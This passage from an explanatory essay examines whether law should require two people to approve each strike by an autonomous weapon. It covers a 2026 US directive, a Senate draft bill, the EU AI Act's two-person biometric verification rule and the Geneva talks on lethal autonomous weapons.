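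In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). The memo also called for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" (WTOP News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The update was due in early September, but no revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

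Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which mentions the same duty of "appropriate" judgement and is meant to make it more specific. People would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators find common causes. However, the draft apparently sets no minimum number of approvers.

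The draft also calls for realistic testing against enemies who adapt. The office responsible for that testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, which would make a trial with thousands of cases difficult.

### Two people to confirm a face

European law comes closer to requiring two approvers, though for identifying people rather than attacking them. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares a face on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

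The two-person requirement in Article 14(5) has broad exceptions. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who he claims to be, such as a fingerprint lock. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14(5) doesn't govern a targeting program. For the biometric systems the requirement does cover, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 because of an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

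The Act requires two people to verify an identification separately, but it doesn't require a blind check or different evidence. Its introductory text allows one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. Two people could therefore comply even if both looked at the same blurred face beside the same suggested name. A military that copied the rule would need to specify what each person must examine.

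### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to a United Nations transcript, its expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work on possible "elements of an instrument". The report isn't binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

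Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability matters for multiple approval because investigators need a record of what each approver saw to check whether they worked independently. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

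Governments disagree on how much the report's references to human control require. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said these references set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the report doesn't require even one person to approve each target.

When the treaty's members met again in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The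 expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

The talks themselves require all 128 states to agree. If each state were independently 99% likely to accept a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. The unanimity rule makes a weak text more likely, and some observers want states to consider a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent.

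### Should the law require a second approver?

No treaty, published treaty draft or public national policy seems to require more than one person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Secret rules of engagement may do so for particular weapons.

The best argument for a legal requirement of two approvals is that it would be specific. A commander can claim that almost any procedure involves "appropriate" judgement, but he can't claim that one officer's approval meets a requirement for two. The rule would also guard against a lone officer misusing the weapon and against an intruder using one officer's account. And it would be odd for European law to require two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it if no law required two people to give approval before a weapon killed someone.

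The obvious objection is that missile defence leaves no time to ask a second person, and a drone that has lost contact can't ask anyone. Requiring two approvers for each target would effectively ban weapons that search for targets without a communications link. Many supporters of the requirement would welcome that, but requiring even one approver for each target would have the same effect. They would do better to argue for the ban openly than to present it as a rule about how many people must approve.

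The second objection is that armed forces could comply without making anyone safer. If a rule requires only two signatures, two officers can satisfy it by relying on the same screen, and their government could then cite their approval as proof of care. Other countries would struggle to detect this because they can't inspect secret strike records. This objection seems stronger than the one about delay, since lawmakers can address delay by exempting missile defence but can't easily write a treaty requirement for independence.

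A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also miss many dangerous mistakes. The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had approved, so such a rule probably wouldn't have applied. There is usually time for two people to check a planned attack on a building in a town, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

The most defensible requirement would therefore cover planned strikes on fixed sites in populated areas, with any type of weapon. Two people would have to verify the target from different sources, record their conclusions before seeing each other's, and keep the evidence for investigators. A country could adopt this requirement in its own military rules without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. The requirement would still depend on honest enforcement, but an inspector general with access to the records could check whether the second person had looked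 at any evidence the first had not.
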